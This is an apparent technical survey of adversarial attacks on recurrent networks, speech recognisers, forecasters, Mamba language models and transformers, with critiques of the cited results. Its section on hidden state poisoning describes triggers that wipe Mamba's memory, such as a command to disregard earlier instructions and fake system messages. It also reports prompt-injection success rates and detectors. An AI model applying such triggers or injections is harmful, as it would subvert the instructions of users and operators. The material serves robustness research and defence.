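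An attack that optimizes only one step ahead could waste perturbations on changes that later steps erase. To check for this, Deka and colleagues computed an optimal-control solution, which takes the whole input into account and balances the final value of V against the total size of the perturbation. They compared the two attacks on a toy network that classifies sine waves by their period and has a hidden state of only two numbers. For one randomly generated wave, both attacks made the network give a wrong answer with more than 94% confidence, and their perturbations changed sign at about the same times. Because the comparison used a single wave and such a small hidden state, it provides little evidence about larger networks.

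They also ask when a damaging perturbation is certain to exist. Their main condition is that the gap e between the perturbed state and the state without the attack grows by itself, even if the attacker stops. For the one-number tanh network, this means the factor from the sensitivity product, w (1 − h²), is greater than 1. If the condition holds, then for any input there is a perturbation that makes the gap grow steadily. A faster version of the attack updates the previous perturbation instead of solving for a new one. It also requires that the input be able to affect the gap, whatever the gap's direction. A tanh network meets this second condition if its input and state have the same size and its matrix of input weights is invertible.

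The guarantee is only that the two states move apart, and the perturbed one may not end up in the region of a wrong class. No tanh network can satisfy the main condition at every possible state, because all states lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between two of them can't grow forever. The condition can hold only for part of a sequence, for example while a network with w = 1.1 has states near zero. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so attacks can succeed without it.

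Deka and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap, in which the recurrent weights appear in an exponent and the input weights only as a multiplier. Small recurrent weights should therefore make a network harder to attack, but they also shorten its memory, as the row for w = 0.5 shows.

In experiments, the online attack cut the test accuracy of a recurrent network that reads MNIST digits one row of pixels at a time from 96% to 61% with a budget of 0.05 per pixel, 30% with 0.1 and 10% with 0.3, which is no better than guessing. Another network, a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), recognised what a person was doing from motion-sensor data with a test accuracy of 93.4%. Targeted attacks made it classify "standing" as "sitting" in every case and as "walking" in 77% of cases, but never as "lying down". Inputs for "lying down" were also the hardest to disturb, with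 only 21% misclassified under attack.

For film reviews, the attack goes through the text once and replaces words in order, choosing from candidates that the language model GPT-2 predicts as likely after the previous four words. In one example, "really bad, so bad" became "really fantastic, so forgive", and an LSTM labelled the review positive although most of its complaints remained. Deka and colleagues show two such reviews but report no success rate.

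### Making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence

The best-known attack on a recurrent network made it output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that divides a recording into 50 frames per second and processes them with LSTMs. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It then produces a transcript by merging repeated symbols and deleting the blanks, so c, c, a, blank, t becomes "cat".

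Many frame sequences lead to the same phrase. The usual training loss for such systems, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm. Carlini and Wagner use this loss to look for a quiet perturbation δ of the recording x:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, target phrase), with the loudness of δ at most τ

The constant c sets the weight given to producing the target phrase relative to keeping δ quiet. Each time the search finds a δ that produces the phrase, it lowers τ and continues until it can't find another. The gradient passes through the entire recogniser, including the step that converts sound waves into frequencies, and the search adjusts the whole recording at once.

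The attack produced the exact target phrase every time in a test on 100 recordings, each paired with ten randomly chosen phrases. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Each additional character in the target phrase required a perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder. The attack could also make the recogniser transcribe music as a chosen phrase, with a louder perturbation (−20 decibels), while a perturbation below −45 decibels was enough to make it output nothing.

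A single FGSM step can make the transcript wrong but can't produce a chosen phrase. Near the original recording, moving in the FGSM direction lowers the loss faster than moving toward a known adversarial example, but it soon stops lowering it. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency conversion and the many LSTM updates, which make the output strongly non-linear. The result is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples work because networks behave almost linearly.

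The attack also failed when a little random noise was added, or when the altered recordings were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Making them withstand noise or MP3 compression required perturbations about 10 or 15 decibels louder. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, later hid perturbations from human listeners under louder sounds and still made the recognizer output every target sentence. They also made perturbations that still worked under simulated room acoustics.

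### Forecasters and intrusion detectors

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 target LSTMs that forecast water or electricity demand. Sensor and weather readings are continuous, so FGSM and PGD work on them without any search for valid words. *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (Homaei, González Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an LSTM that predicts water consumption in a Spanish supply network. FGSM changed each input by at most 1% of its range and raised the model's average percentage error from 24.4% to 32.8%. For a second version of the model, the error rose from 25.0% to 35.6%.

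PGD did hardly any better, with 32.8% and 35.7%. The loss must be nearly linear over so small a range, unlike the loss in speech recognition. The forecasts were also poor already, so the attack only raised the error from about a quarter to about a third. Homaei and colleagues also vary the size of the changes over time to make them harder to notice, but they support this with plots and do not test it against a detector. Ghahremani, Podshyvalin and Taheri (2026), in *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models*, report that forecasters written by a language model are also vulnerable, and that defences reduce the damage.

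An attacker may be able to do more damage by choosing which readings to change. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks*, attacked models that forecast a building's electricity load from the previous 72 hours of data. They altered only the weather inputs, which often come from outside services. At each iteration, their attack changes the n weather entries with the largest gradients. A black-box version estimates the gradients by querying the forecaster.

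With n = 10, the sparse attack raised the LSTM's squared error by 2.41 times as much as PGD did, on average over seven building types. For a model that places convolutional layers before the LSTM, the figure was 3.43. Chao and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in a small number of entries. The comparison is not entirely clear, because the attack can pick a different ten entries at each iteration and so may change more than ten in total. PGD apparently changed 72 entries, which would fit a single weather variable over the whole window, while the sparse attack could choose among four variables.

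They then used the altered forecasts to plan how to restore power after a simulated blackout. In three of the four sections of the test grid, changing four to eight entries was enough to make the plan fail. In the worst case, four changed entries left 81% of a section's load without power.

Both forecasting attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input, a practice that comes from work on images. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises this practice because the perturbations can be inconsistent over time. A forecaster with a 72-hour window uses the same reading in 72 successive inputs, and separate perturbations can give that reading a different value each time. An attacker who tampers with a sensor once can't do that. The online attack of Deka and colleagues avoids the problem because it changes each reading only once, on arrival.

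An online attacker can also choose when to act. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked fewer than 10% of the time steps in a stream of household electricity data and report up to 2.42 times the forecast error. Their target was a convolutional network, but the method needs only gradients and could also attack an LSTM. The 2.42 figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because it counts errors only at the attacked steps, and the attack acts when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe wide intervals as a sign of confidence, but they normally indicate uncertainty, so errors at those steps would tend to be large even without an attack.

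An altered input to an intrusion detector has to fool the model and still achieve the attacker's goal. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) covers LSTM and GRU models that monitor the messages between a car's electronic components. Some altered message sequences escaped detection completely and still achieved the attacker's goal. Others escaped only because the perturbation had destroyed their malicious content, so sending them had almost the same effect as sending nothing.

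## Overwriting the memory of state-space language models

Mamba, a state-space architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, can lose information from earlier text much as an LSTM does when its forget gate closes. Like a recurrent network, it keeps only a fixed-size hidden state. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in attention, but it can't go back to an earlier token.

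### How a few tokens can erase the state

A Mamba block updates its state by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where A_t sets how much of the old state stays and B_t how strongly the new token enters. Both depend on the current token through a step size Δ_t, a positive number that the block computes from x_t. For a single entry of the state, with a learned negative number a,

A_t = exp(Δ_t a)

B_t = (A_t − 1) B / a

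The block computes B from the token as well. With a = −1, the second formula becomes B_t = (1 − A_t) B, so a large step both shrinks the old content and gives the new token more weight:

| Step size | Old state kept per token | Weight on new token | Old state left after six tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0000015% |

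Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. Take a set of tokens for which the factor A_t is never larger than ρ, with ρ below 1. After L such tokens, at most ρ^L of the old state's size remains. Let m be the largest contribution that any token in the set can add, and let the run end with that token. The last token's contribution then outweighs everything left of the old state once

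L > log(‖h‖ / m) / (−log ρ)

If the old state is ten times as large as m and ρ is 0.5, four tokens are enough.

The argument also applies to ordinary text. Because a is negative and Δ_t positive, every token in Mamba has a factor below 1, so any long enough text overwrites the state. A short attack needs tokens with a small ρ, and ρ is the largest factor across all entries of the state, so one slowly fading entry keeps ρ close to 1. Whether the vocabulary contains such tokens has to be tested by experiment. Le Mercier and colleagues built six-token strings for the first block of Mamba-2.8b, trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. After the best string, the state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not a paper abstract had come before the string (a cosine similarity of 0.997).

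A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. A later token can take attention weight away from them but can't change them, and a question at the end of the prompt can still give them a high weight.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, reached a similar conclusion about Mamba by a different method. They proved that a token's influence on later outputs decays exponentially with distance in state-space models, and measured such a decay in Mamba models of several sizes. They then trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, each read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and corrupted either the first or the last 32 pixels with random noise. The table shows percentage accuracy. RWKV and H3 are related models that also carry a running state.

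| Model | No noise | First 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

When the last 32 pixels of an image were noisy, Mamba did barely better than guessing among the ten classes, even though the first 992 were clean. The transformer lost more accuracy when the noise was at the start. H3 lost far less than Mamba, so the effect varies a lot among state-space models. Wang and colleagues used random noise, and an attacker who searched for the worst pixels could presumably do more damage with fewer of them.

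They also propose a repair that fixes one entry of A_t at 1 so that no token can shrink that part of the state. In a two-layer Mamba that had to recall 256 pairs of items, this raised accuracy from 36.0% to 56.4%. Fixing a second entry at 0 and using four layers raised it to 81.6%. The recall test involved no attacker. Although no token can erase the protected entry, an attacker could still add misleading content to it.

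### Testing the attack on paper abstracts

Le Mercier and colleagues call the attack hidden state poisoning. Despite the name, it is an evasion attack, since it changes only the prompt. To measure it, they collected 120 NeurIPS 2025 abstracts, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training, and wrote two true-or-false questions about each. In the main test, a prompt contains one abstract, a short trigger, six unrelated abstracts, and a question about the first abstract, in that order.

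The score corrects for guessing:

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

An accuracy of 50% or less therefore scores 0, and 75% scores 0.5. The seven triggers are short pieces of ordinary English. One is a command to disregard earlier instructions. Others imitate a system message about lost data, or an answer in which the model claims to have forgotten everything.

| Model | No trigger | Average over seven triggers | Worst trigger |
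|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b (transformer) | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b, with reminder | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (hybrid), with reminder | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

Mamba's score fell by an average of 62%, which sounds larger than it is because Mamba already performed poorly at reading. Its plain accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, from about 62.1% to 54.5%.

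The drop in accuracy is very unlikely to be noise. Across all prompts without a trigger, Mamba answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly, which is clearly better than guessing. Five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 points, even after a correction for testing seven triggers at once. The plain command and a fake spam alert each lowered accuracy by less than two points, and neither drop was significant.

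A reminder after the unrelated abstracts to remember the first abstract raised Mamba's score to 0.275 without a trigger and 0.165 with one, so the triggers still lowered the score by 40%. A warning at the start of the prompt to ignore any request to forget had the opposite effect, lowering the score without a trigger to 0.192.

Most of the damage a fake answer does to Mamba's accuracy comes from its format, whatever it claims. Le Mercier and colleagues compared two fake answers with nearly the same wording. One described the earlier content as unsafe and permanently deleted, the other as safe and permanently kept. The first lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points and the second by 5.4, while a neutral sentence about a lighthouse lowered it by about one point.

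Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, uses one factor for each group of state entries, called a head. A single small factor therefore erases an entire head, but an attacker has to find tokens that do this in many heads at once. Three of the seven triggers raised Mamba-2's score and four lowered it. Le Mercier and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new triggers and revise them based on the scores. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced the score to 0, all of them fake answers. But Mamba-2 started from an accuracy of only 56%, so a score of 0 can mean a loss of as little as six points. Le Mercier and colleagues also report the same scores that the search used to select triggers, which favours lucky results.

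### Whether the architecture is to blame

Le Mercier and colleagues argue that the weakness is architectural. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b are well matched because they have the same size and training text, and neither was trained to follow instructions. However, Pythia answered only about 52% of the questions correctly before any attack, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. SmolLM3, a capable transformer, resisted all seven triggers, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable instruction-tuned Mamba, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

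The results for hybrids are also inconclusive. Jamba has 52 billion parameters, and seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers, yet its score never fell below 0.99 under the seven triggers. Nemotron has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, and its score clearly fell only under the fake spam alert. The attention layers may have recovered what the other layers lost, as Le Mercier and colleagues suggest, or instruction tuning may have protected both models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a new task in the input, provides some evidence of a weakness in hybrids. Adding trigger-like text before the hidden task raised the injection's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba. The same change raised it from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter one.

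One trigger did reduce Jamba's benchmark score to 0. A genetic algorithm found it while searching for strings that overwrite the first block, and it contains a special token that marks the end of a text. It also reduced Mamba and Pythia to 0, so it isn't evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models, although Pythia's accuracy was below two points without the trigger. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. A scoring error may also have contributed to the result. With certain triggers, the benchmark's program cut off the start of each answer, so "True" became "rue" and was counted as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues corrected this in their main results, but in a longer list of triggers they mark the end-of-text token, used alone on Mamba, as affected.

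The contraction argument plausibly explains why the triggers damage Mamba-2.8b, but the genetic algorithm's results give some reason to doubt it. Most of the strings the algorithm found overwrote the first block's state almost completely, yet they did less damage on the benchmark than the handwritten triggers. Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks, each with its own state, and wiping the first evidently leaves enough information in the others.

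### Signs of the attack inside the network

Le Mercier and colleagues searched the later blocks for the missing step. They measured the size of each block's output at the token right after a trigger, and report that larger outputs in blocks 28 to 37 correlated with lower scores. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97.

The correlation of −0.97 seems to include the scoring error, because the published sizes and scores for prompts with the reminder produce it only if the fake spam alert has its old, faulty score of 0. With the corrected score of 0.275, the correlation is about −0.1. Without that trigger it is −0.94, but with only seven points. A separate experiment gives the idea firmer support. When the genetic algorithm searched for strings that enlarge block 29's output, the best one lowered Mamba's score to 0.117, which is below the scores for six of the seven handwritten triggers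 with the reminder.

A detector can work even if the correlation doesn't hold, as long as triggers leave a recognisable trace. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a detector that runs a document through Mamba before it reaches any other model. For each token, the detector summarises the outputs of 26 blocks in 409 numbers, which a set of decision trees uses to label the token as malicious or harmless. They trained it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unaltered, with one or two of 15 triggers inserted, and with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places.

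The results below are F1 scores for whole documents. An F1 score combines the share of attacked résumés that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The version of the detector tested here uses the 200 most informative numbers.

| Triggers in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All present in training | 99.3% |
| One trigger absent from training | 96.9% |
| A whole family of triggers absent from training, average of three | 91.6% |
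| The hardest of these families | 82.2% |

In the hardest case, the detector missed about 17% of the attacked résumés, and about 18% of its alarms were false. It often raised false alarms at semicolons and the word "I", which could disadvantage applicants with certain writing styles. Le Mercier and colleagues tested only résumés and did not try an adaptive attack. They interpret the trace as a sign of a corrupted state, but block outputs also reflect what a token means, so the detector may partly be responding to words about commands and forgetting.

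*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), which comes from outside the group, attacks the retention factor directly, using PGD to find prompts that make the largest factor in A_t as small as possible. On a Mamba with 130 million parameters, the average factor reportedly fell from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. If correct, this would be the most direct evidence for the contraction argument, but there are reasons for caution. Bonetto reports losses of 42 to 53 points on tasks that include school mathematics and programming, although a model this small normally solves hardly any such problems. In another test, capping the factor at 0.99 in a single layer cut accuracy from 100% to 2%, even though the model supposedly works well at a natural average of 0.98. The cap therefore seems to break the network in some way other than by shortening its memory.

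Bonetto also describes a detector that monitors the factors in all 24 layers. Its F1 score was 0.96 against ordinary attacks and 0.84 against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how the detector worked. A version that monitored only one layer did much worse, because the average factor in that layer was nearly the same for harmless prompts (0.89) and adaptive attacks (0.91).

### Training state-space classifiers to resist attack

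As with an LSTM's forget gate, a factor close to 1 preserves an attacker's changes along with the useful content. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) analyzes this effect in SpaceTime, a state-space forecaster. It treats the forecast as a matrix H times the past readings. The most damaging change of a given total size is then in the direction that H stretches most, which can be calculated without a search. For long inputs, the part of the network that reads the past must be stable, and for forecasts that reach far ahead, so must the part that produces the forecast. Otherwise, a small change grows at every step.

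Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, tested whether adversarial training can teach such networks to damp these changes, using image classifiers that read one pixel at a time. Of the five models, S4, DSS and S5 use the same A and B at every step, Mamba computes them from the input, and Mega adds attention to a simple state-space layer. After ordinary training, all five had less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. The next table shows percentage accuracy after training with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

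| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, TRADES | 10-step PGD, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

Every model gained robustness and lost clean accuracy. Mega did best on every measure, and Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps while input-dependent factors don't. Training directly on PGD examples gave a different ranking. Mega still had the highest accuracy under PGD (40.5%), but it had the lowest under AutoAttack (25.8%), where Mamba had the highest (33.1%). Mega also overfitted. Its accuracy under PGD peaked at epoch 39 of 180 and had dropped to 30.7% by the end, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

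Results on MNIST show that testing robustness with a single attack can be misleading. After training on PGD examples, S4 correctly classified 99.9% of digits attacked with PGD, but only 53.3% of clean digits and 0.3% of digits attacked with AutoAttack. A network that does better on attacked images than on clean ones has probably learned to recognise the perturbation, which PGD computes from the correct label.

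Qi and colleagues explain the differences between components with bounds on how far a perturbation can move the output. In models with fixed A and B, the expected error has a lower bound that depends on those parameters and grows with sequence length. Training can reduce this bound by shrinking the parameters, but then the network also responds less to the image. For Mamba, they argue that the error can become almost unlimited, because the formula for B_t contains the inverse of Δ_t a, which grows without limit as the step size approaches zero. This part of the argument fails because the term that multiplies the inverse shrinks just as fast. With a = −1, B_t equals (1 − A_t) B, which goes to zero.

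Their measurements are more convincing than this explanation. They compared the internal signals for clean and attacked images before and after each component. The state-space layers widened the difference in every model, by more than 40-fold in Mamba trained with TRADES. Attention narrowed it. After training on PGD examples, the reduction was over 90% on training images but only about 60% on test images, which fits Mega's overfitting.

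They then replaced attention with a much simpler, small learned layer that rescales and shifts each output of the state-space layer. With TRADES training, this raised DSS's accuracy from 65.1% to 69.4% on clean images and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack, level with Mega. But when they trained the same version of DSS on PGD examples, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.7% to 28.5%, though two variants with a different activation function improved it by about two points.

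## Diverting attention in transformers

Attention helped reduce the effect of small pixel changes on Qi and colleagues' state-space classifiers, but an attacker can also exploit it, because raising one token's score takes weight from all the others.

### How one token can take most of the weight

Suppose a head covers 100 tokens, and 99 of them have a score of 0 for the current query. If the remaining token has a score of s, softmax gives it the weight

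e^s / (e^s + 99)

| Score of the token | Its weight | Weight left for the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

That one token gets half of the weight at a score of about 4.6, and at a score of 8 the head's output is almost entirely that token's value. A longer text offers little protection, because with 10,000 tokens the score needed for half of the weight only rises to 9.2.

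An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d, where d is their length. For vectors of 64 numbers, each either +1 or −1, the product is typically about 8 in size and the score about 1 if the signs match only by chance, but the product is 64 and the score is 8 if all the signs match. To draw attention to a token, the attacker therefore changes the input so that the token's key points in the same direction as the queries.

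This calculation does not include distance in the sequence, so an attention head can give a token 70 places away the same weight as a neighbour, unless the positional encoding lowers the distant token's score. Some heads favour nearby tokens, but a distant token can make up for that with a higher score. In the earlier recurrent example, by contrast, the first word of a 71-word review had about 0.0006 of the last word's influence on the final state.

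An attacker who captures one head rarely captures the whole model. A large BERT has 16 heads in each layer, each with its own queries and keys, and the other 15 may still pass on the normal context. Each layer also adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. But the damage can spread in the next layer, because every token that attended to the attacker's token now carries some of its content. A head in that layer can pick up this content without giving the attacker's token any weight.

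### Patches that attract the queries

Vision transformers cut an image into square tiles and treat each tile as a token. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) overwrote a single 16 × 16 pixel tile in the top left corner, which is 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. Their attack is white-box and can set the tile's pixels to any value, so the patch is plainly visible.

An ordinary attack on the classification loss makes poor use of the attention weights. The slope of a token's weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.01 at a weight of 0.01, 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.03 at 0.97. The gradient through the weight of a token that starts with little attention is therefore almost zero. In most of the layers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values.

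Their loss avoids the problem by using the scores before softmax:

L = (1/n) Σ q_j · k* / √d, summed over all n queries q_j

Here k* is the key of the attacked tile. The attack rescales the queries and keys to an average length of 1, computes L for every head and layer, and combines the results as log Σ e^L, which gives more weight to the heads where L is already high. It adds this term to the classification loss and maximises the sum with 250 steps of PGD. Another version uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers the information the model uses to classify the image.

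One key can attract many queries only if the queries lie close together. In a simulation, the attack needed smaller changes when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the inputs averaged far from zero, which separates queries and keys into two clusters. Trained models seem to meet these conditions. The product of the two matrices in the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, can stretch a vector by a factor of 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

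The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. PGD here uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. DeiT is a variant of ViT that needs less training data.

| Model | No attack | Classification loss only | With class-token attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 × 384 images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
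| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The attention loss strengthened the attack wherever accuracy could still fall, but the classification loss had already caused most of the drop. The results are therefore stronger evidence that one tile can make a vision transformer fail than that diverted attention is the cause. The choice of loss still matters, since a rival method that raises the weights after softmax left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy.

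Targeting only the highest-scoring head in the highest-scoring layer made the attack far less effective than using no attention loss, leaving ViT-B with 45.5% accuracy. The patch's position hardly mattered for ViT-B, which had 0.2% accuracy with the patch in the centre, but moving the patch there reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 49.0% to 31.1%. The patch's size mattered more for ViT-B, which kept 50.1% accuracy when the patch was 8 × 8 pixels, a quarter of a tile.

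The evidence is stronger for DETR, a detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Detectors are usually rated by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, at most 0.64% of the image, in 100 photographs and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere in the image. On the version with a ResNet-101 backbone, mAP fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when they optimized the patch with a loss on the detector's output, and to 2.1 when they used only a loss on the first encoder layer's attention. Across four versions of DETR and three patch sizes, the attention loss alone lowered mAP more than the output loss in 9 of 12 cases. It had no advantage on the ResNet-50 version with the smallest patch.

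### Corrupting attention with invisible changes

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query samples only a few points in the image, so a single key can no longer attract all the queries. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that gets around this with two patches, one of which redirects the sampling of nearby tokens towards the other.

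Jayasundara and colleagues attack without a patch, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a 255-point scale, which they consider imperceptible. Their attack first runs the detector on the clean image to find which tokens lie inside the detected boxes. It then makes a corrupted copy of those tokens' scores in the last encoder layer. Ten steps of PGD move the actual scores towards the corrupted ones by reducing the squared difference between them, a loss that does not include the detector's output.

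The experiments corrupted the attention scores in four ways. Dispersion sets all scores to 0, so the weights become equal. Re-ranking reverses the order of the scores, and permutation shuffles them. Peak suppression gives the highest score to the key that had the lowest score and makes all the others equal. The table shows mAP on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset. DINO is a descendant of DETR with deformable attention.

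| Change to the image | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| AFOG, an attack on the detection loss | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Dispersion | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Re-ranking | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Permutation | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Peak suppression | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Dispersion's advantage over AFOG was much smaller on some other detectors. On the largest, which has over a billion parameters, dispersion reduced mAP from 62.1 to 11.6, and AFOG reduced it to 12.2. Perturbations computed on DETR-R50 also transferred to a DINO with the same backbone, reducing its mAP from 49.2 to 12.2.

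Two further tests are consistent with the softmax argument and with how damage spreads through layers. Attacking the attention weights after softmax instead of the scores before it was much less effective, leaving DETR with an mAP of 7.96 under dispersion. Attacking only the last of the six encoder layers worked best, while attacking only the third left an mAP of 7.36. The last layer feeds the decoder directly, so no later encoder layer can correct its output.

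Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, but their experiments don't establish this. The perturbation reaches the encoder's attention through the backbone, the network that first turns the image into features, and may ruin those features on the way. The result for dispersion on DINO suggests this, because mAP fell by more than 90% even though giving equal weights to a few sampled points seems a mild fault. Random noise is too weak a control, since it isn't optimised to change anything. A better test would restore the clean attention weights during the attack and see whether detection recovers.

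*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a related loss to minimize the overlap between the last layer's attention on the attacked image and on the clean image. This reduces the attention weight of tokens that had the most, and softmax redistributes it to tokens that had less.

### Testing whether diverted attention causes the error

Changing the attention weights directly is a better test of whether they cause the error. *AtPatch* (2026) reports such a test on a backdoored vision transformer trained on MNIST digits. Across 100 images on which the backdoor worked, the trigger's tokens received an average weight of 0.71. In the 100-token example, a weight that high would require a score of about 5.5. Setting all attention to those tokens to zero left only 3 of the 100 attacks working. But this also hides the trigger's content from the other tokens, so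 it can't show whether an unusually high weight was necessary.

In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) took altered product reviews that had fooled a large BERT and ran them through the model again, using the attention weights from the original reviews in every layer. They used only altered reviews whose tokens matched the original's one to one. With the original attention weights, BERT correctly classified 91% of the reviews altered by TextFooler. For two other attacks, TextBugger (misspellings and word swaps) and PWWS (synonyms), the figure was 87%.

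This supports the idea that word substitutions work largely by diverting attention. But the restored weights come from a run in which the model gave the right answer, so in the later layers they may carry information about that answer, which could also explain the result. Using weights from a different review with the opposite label would help separate the two explanations.

### Masking the most attended tokens

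If an altered word tends to draw too much attention, a defence can cut the weight of whatever draws the most. In the dynamic attention of Shen and colleagues, each layer works as follows:

1. Add up the attention that each token receives, over all heads and queries.
2. Draw a random number m, between 10% and 20% of the text's length.
3. Multiply the weights of the m most attended tokens by a factor β, which is 0 for the fully fine-tuned BERT.

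For a review of 36 tokens, m lies between 3 and 7. Each layer makes a new draw in every run, so an attacker can't rely on a fixed set of masked tokens. A masked token keeps its own vector, because the layer adds its output to that vector.

The method needs no retraining and left BERT's accuracy on clean reviews at 93%. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the last two columns, the attacker generated the adversarial texts on an undefended model and then tried them on another.

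| Attack | Direct, undefended | Direct, defended | Transfer to defended model | Transfer to undefended retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 38.1 | 41.9 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| TextFooler | 47.5 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| PWWS | 61.3 | 55.3 | 33.0 | 57.7 |

When attackers could query the defended model, the defence made two of the three attacks more successful, although TextFooler needed 651 queries per text instead of 379. Transfer attacks make the defence look better because they used only texts that had fooled the original model. Most adversarial texts are fragile, and training a second model on the same data, without the defence, was enough to stop more than half of TextFooler's. Compared with that second model, the defence stopped only 8 percentage points more of TextFooler's texts, and 25 points more of PWWS's.

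For a spam filter, the success rate of direct TextFooler attacks fell from 44.0% to 16.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.7%. But for a detector of toxic tweets, the attack success rate rose from 41.7% to 45.3%.

Random defences are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. When Shen and colleagues submitted each transferred TextFooler text ten times and counted the attack as successful if it caused at least one error, the success rate rose from 33.5% to 47.5%. Dropout, a defence that switches off random neurons, did far worse, with the attack's success rate rising from 46.6% to 93.2%.

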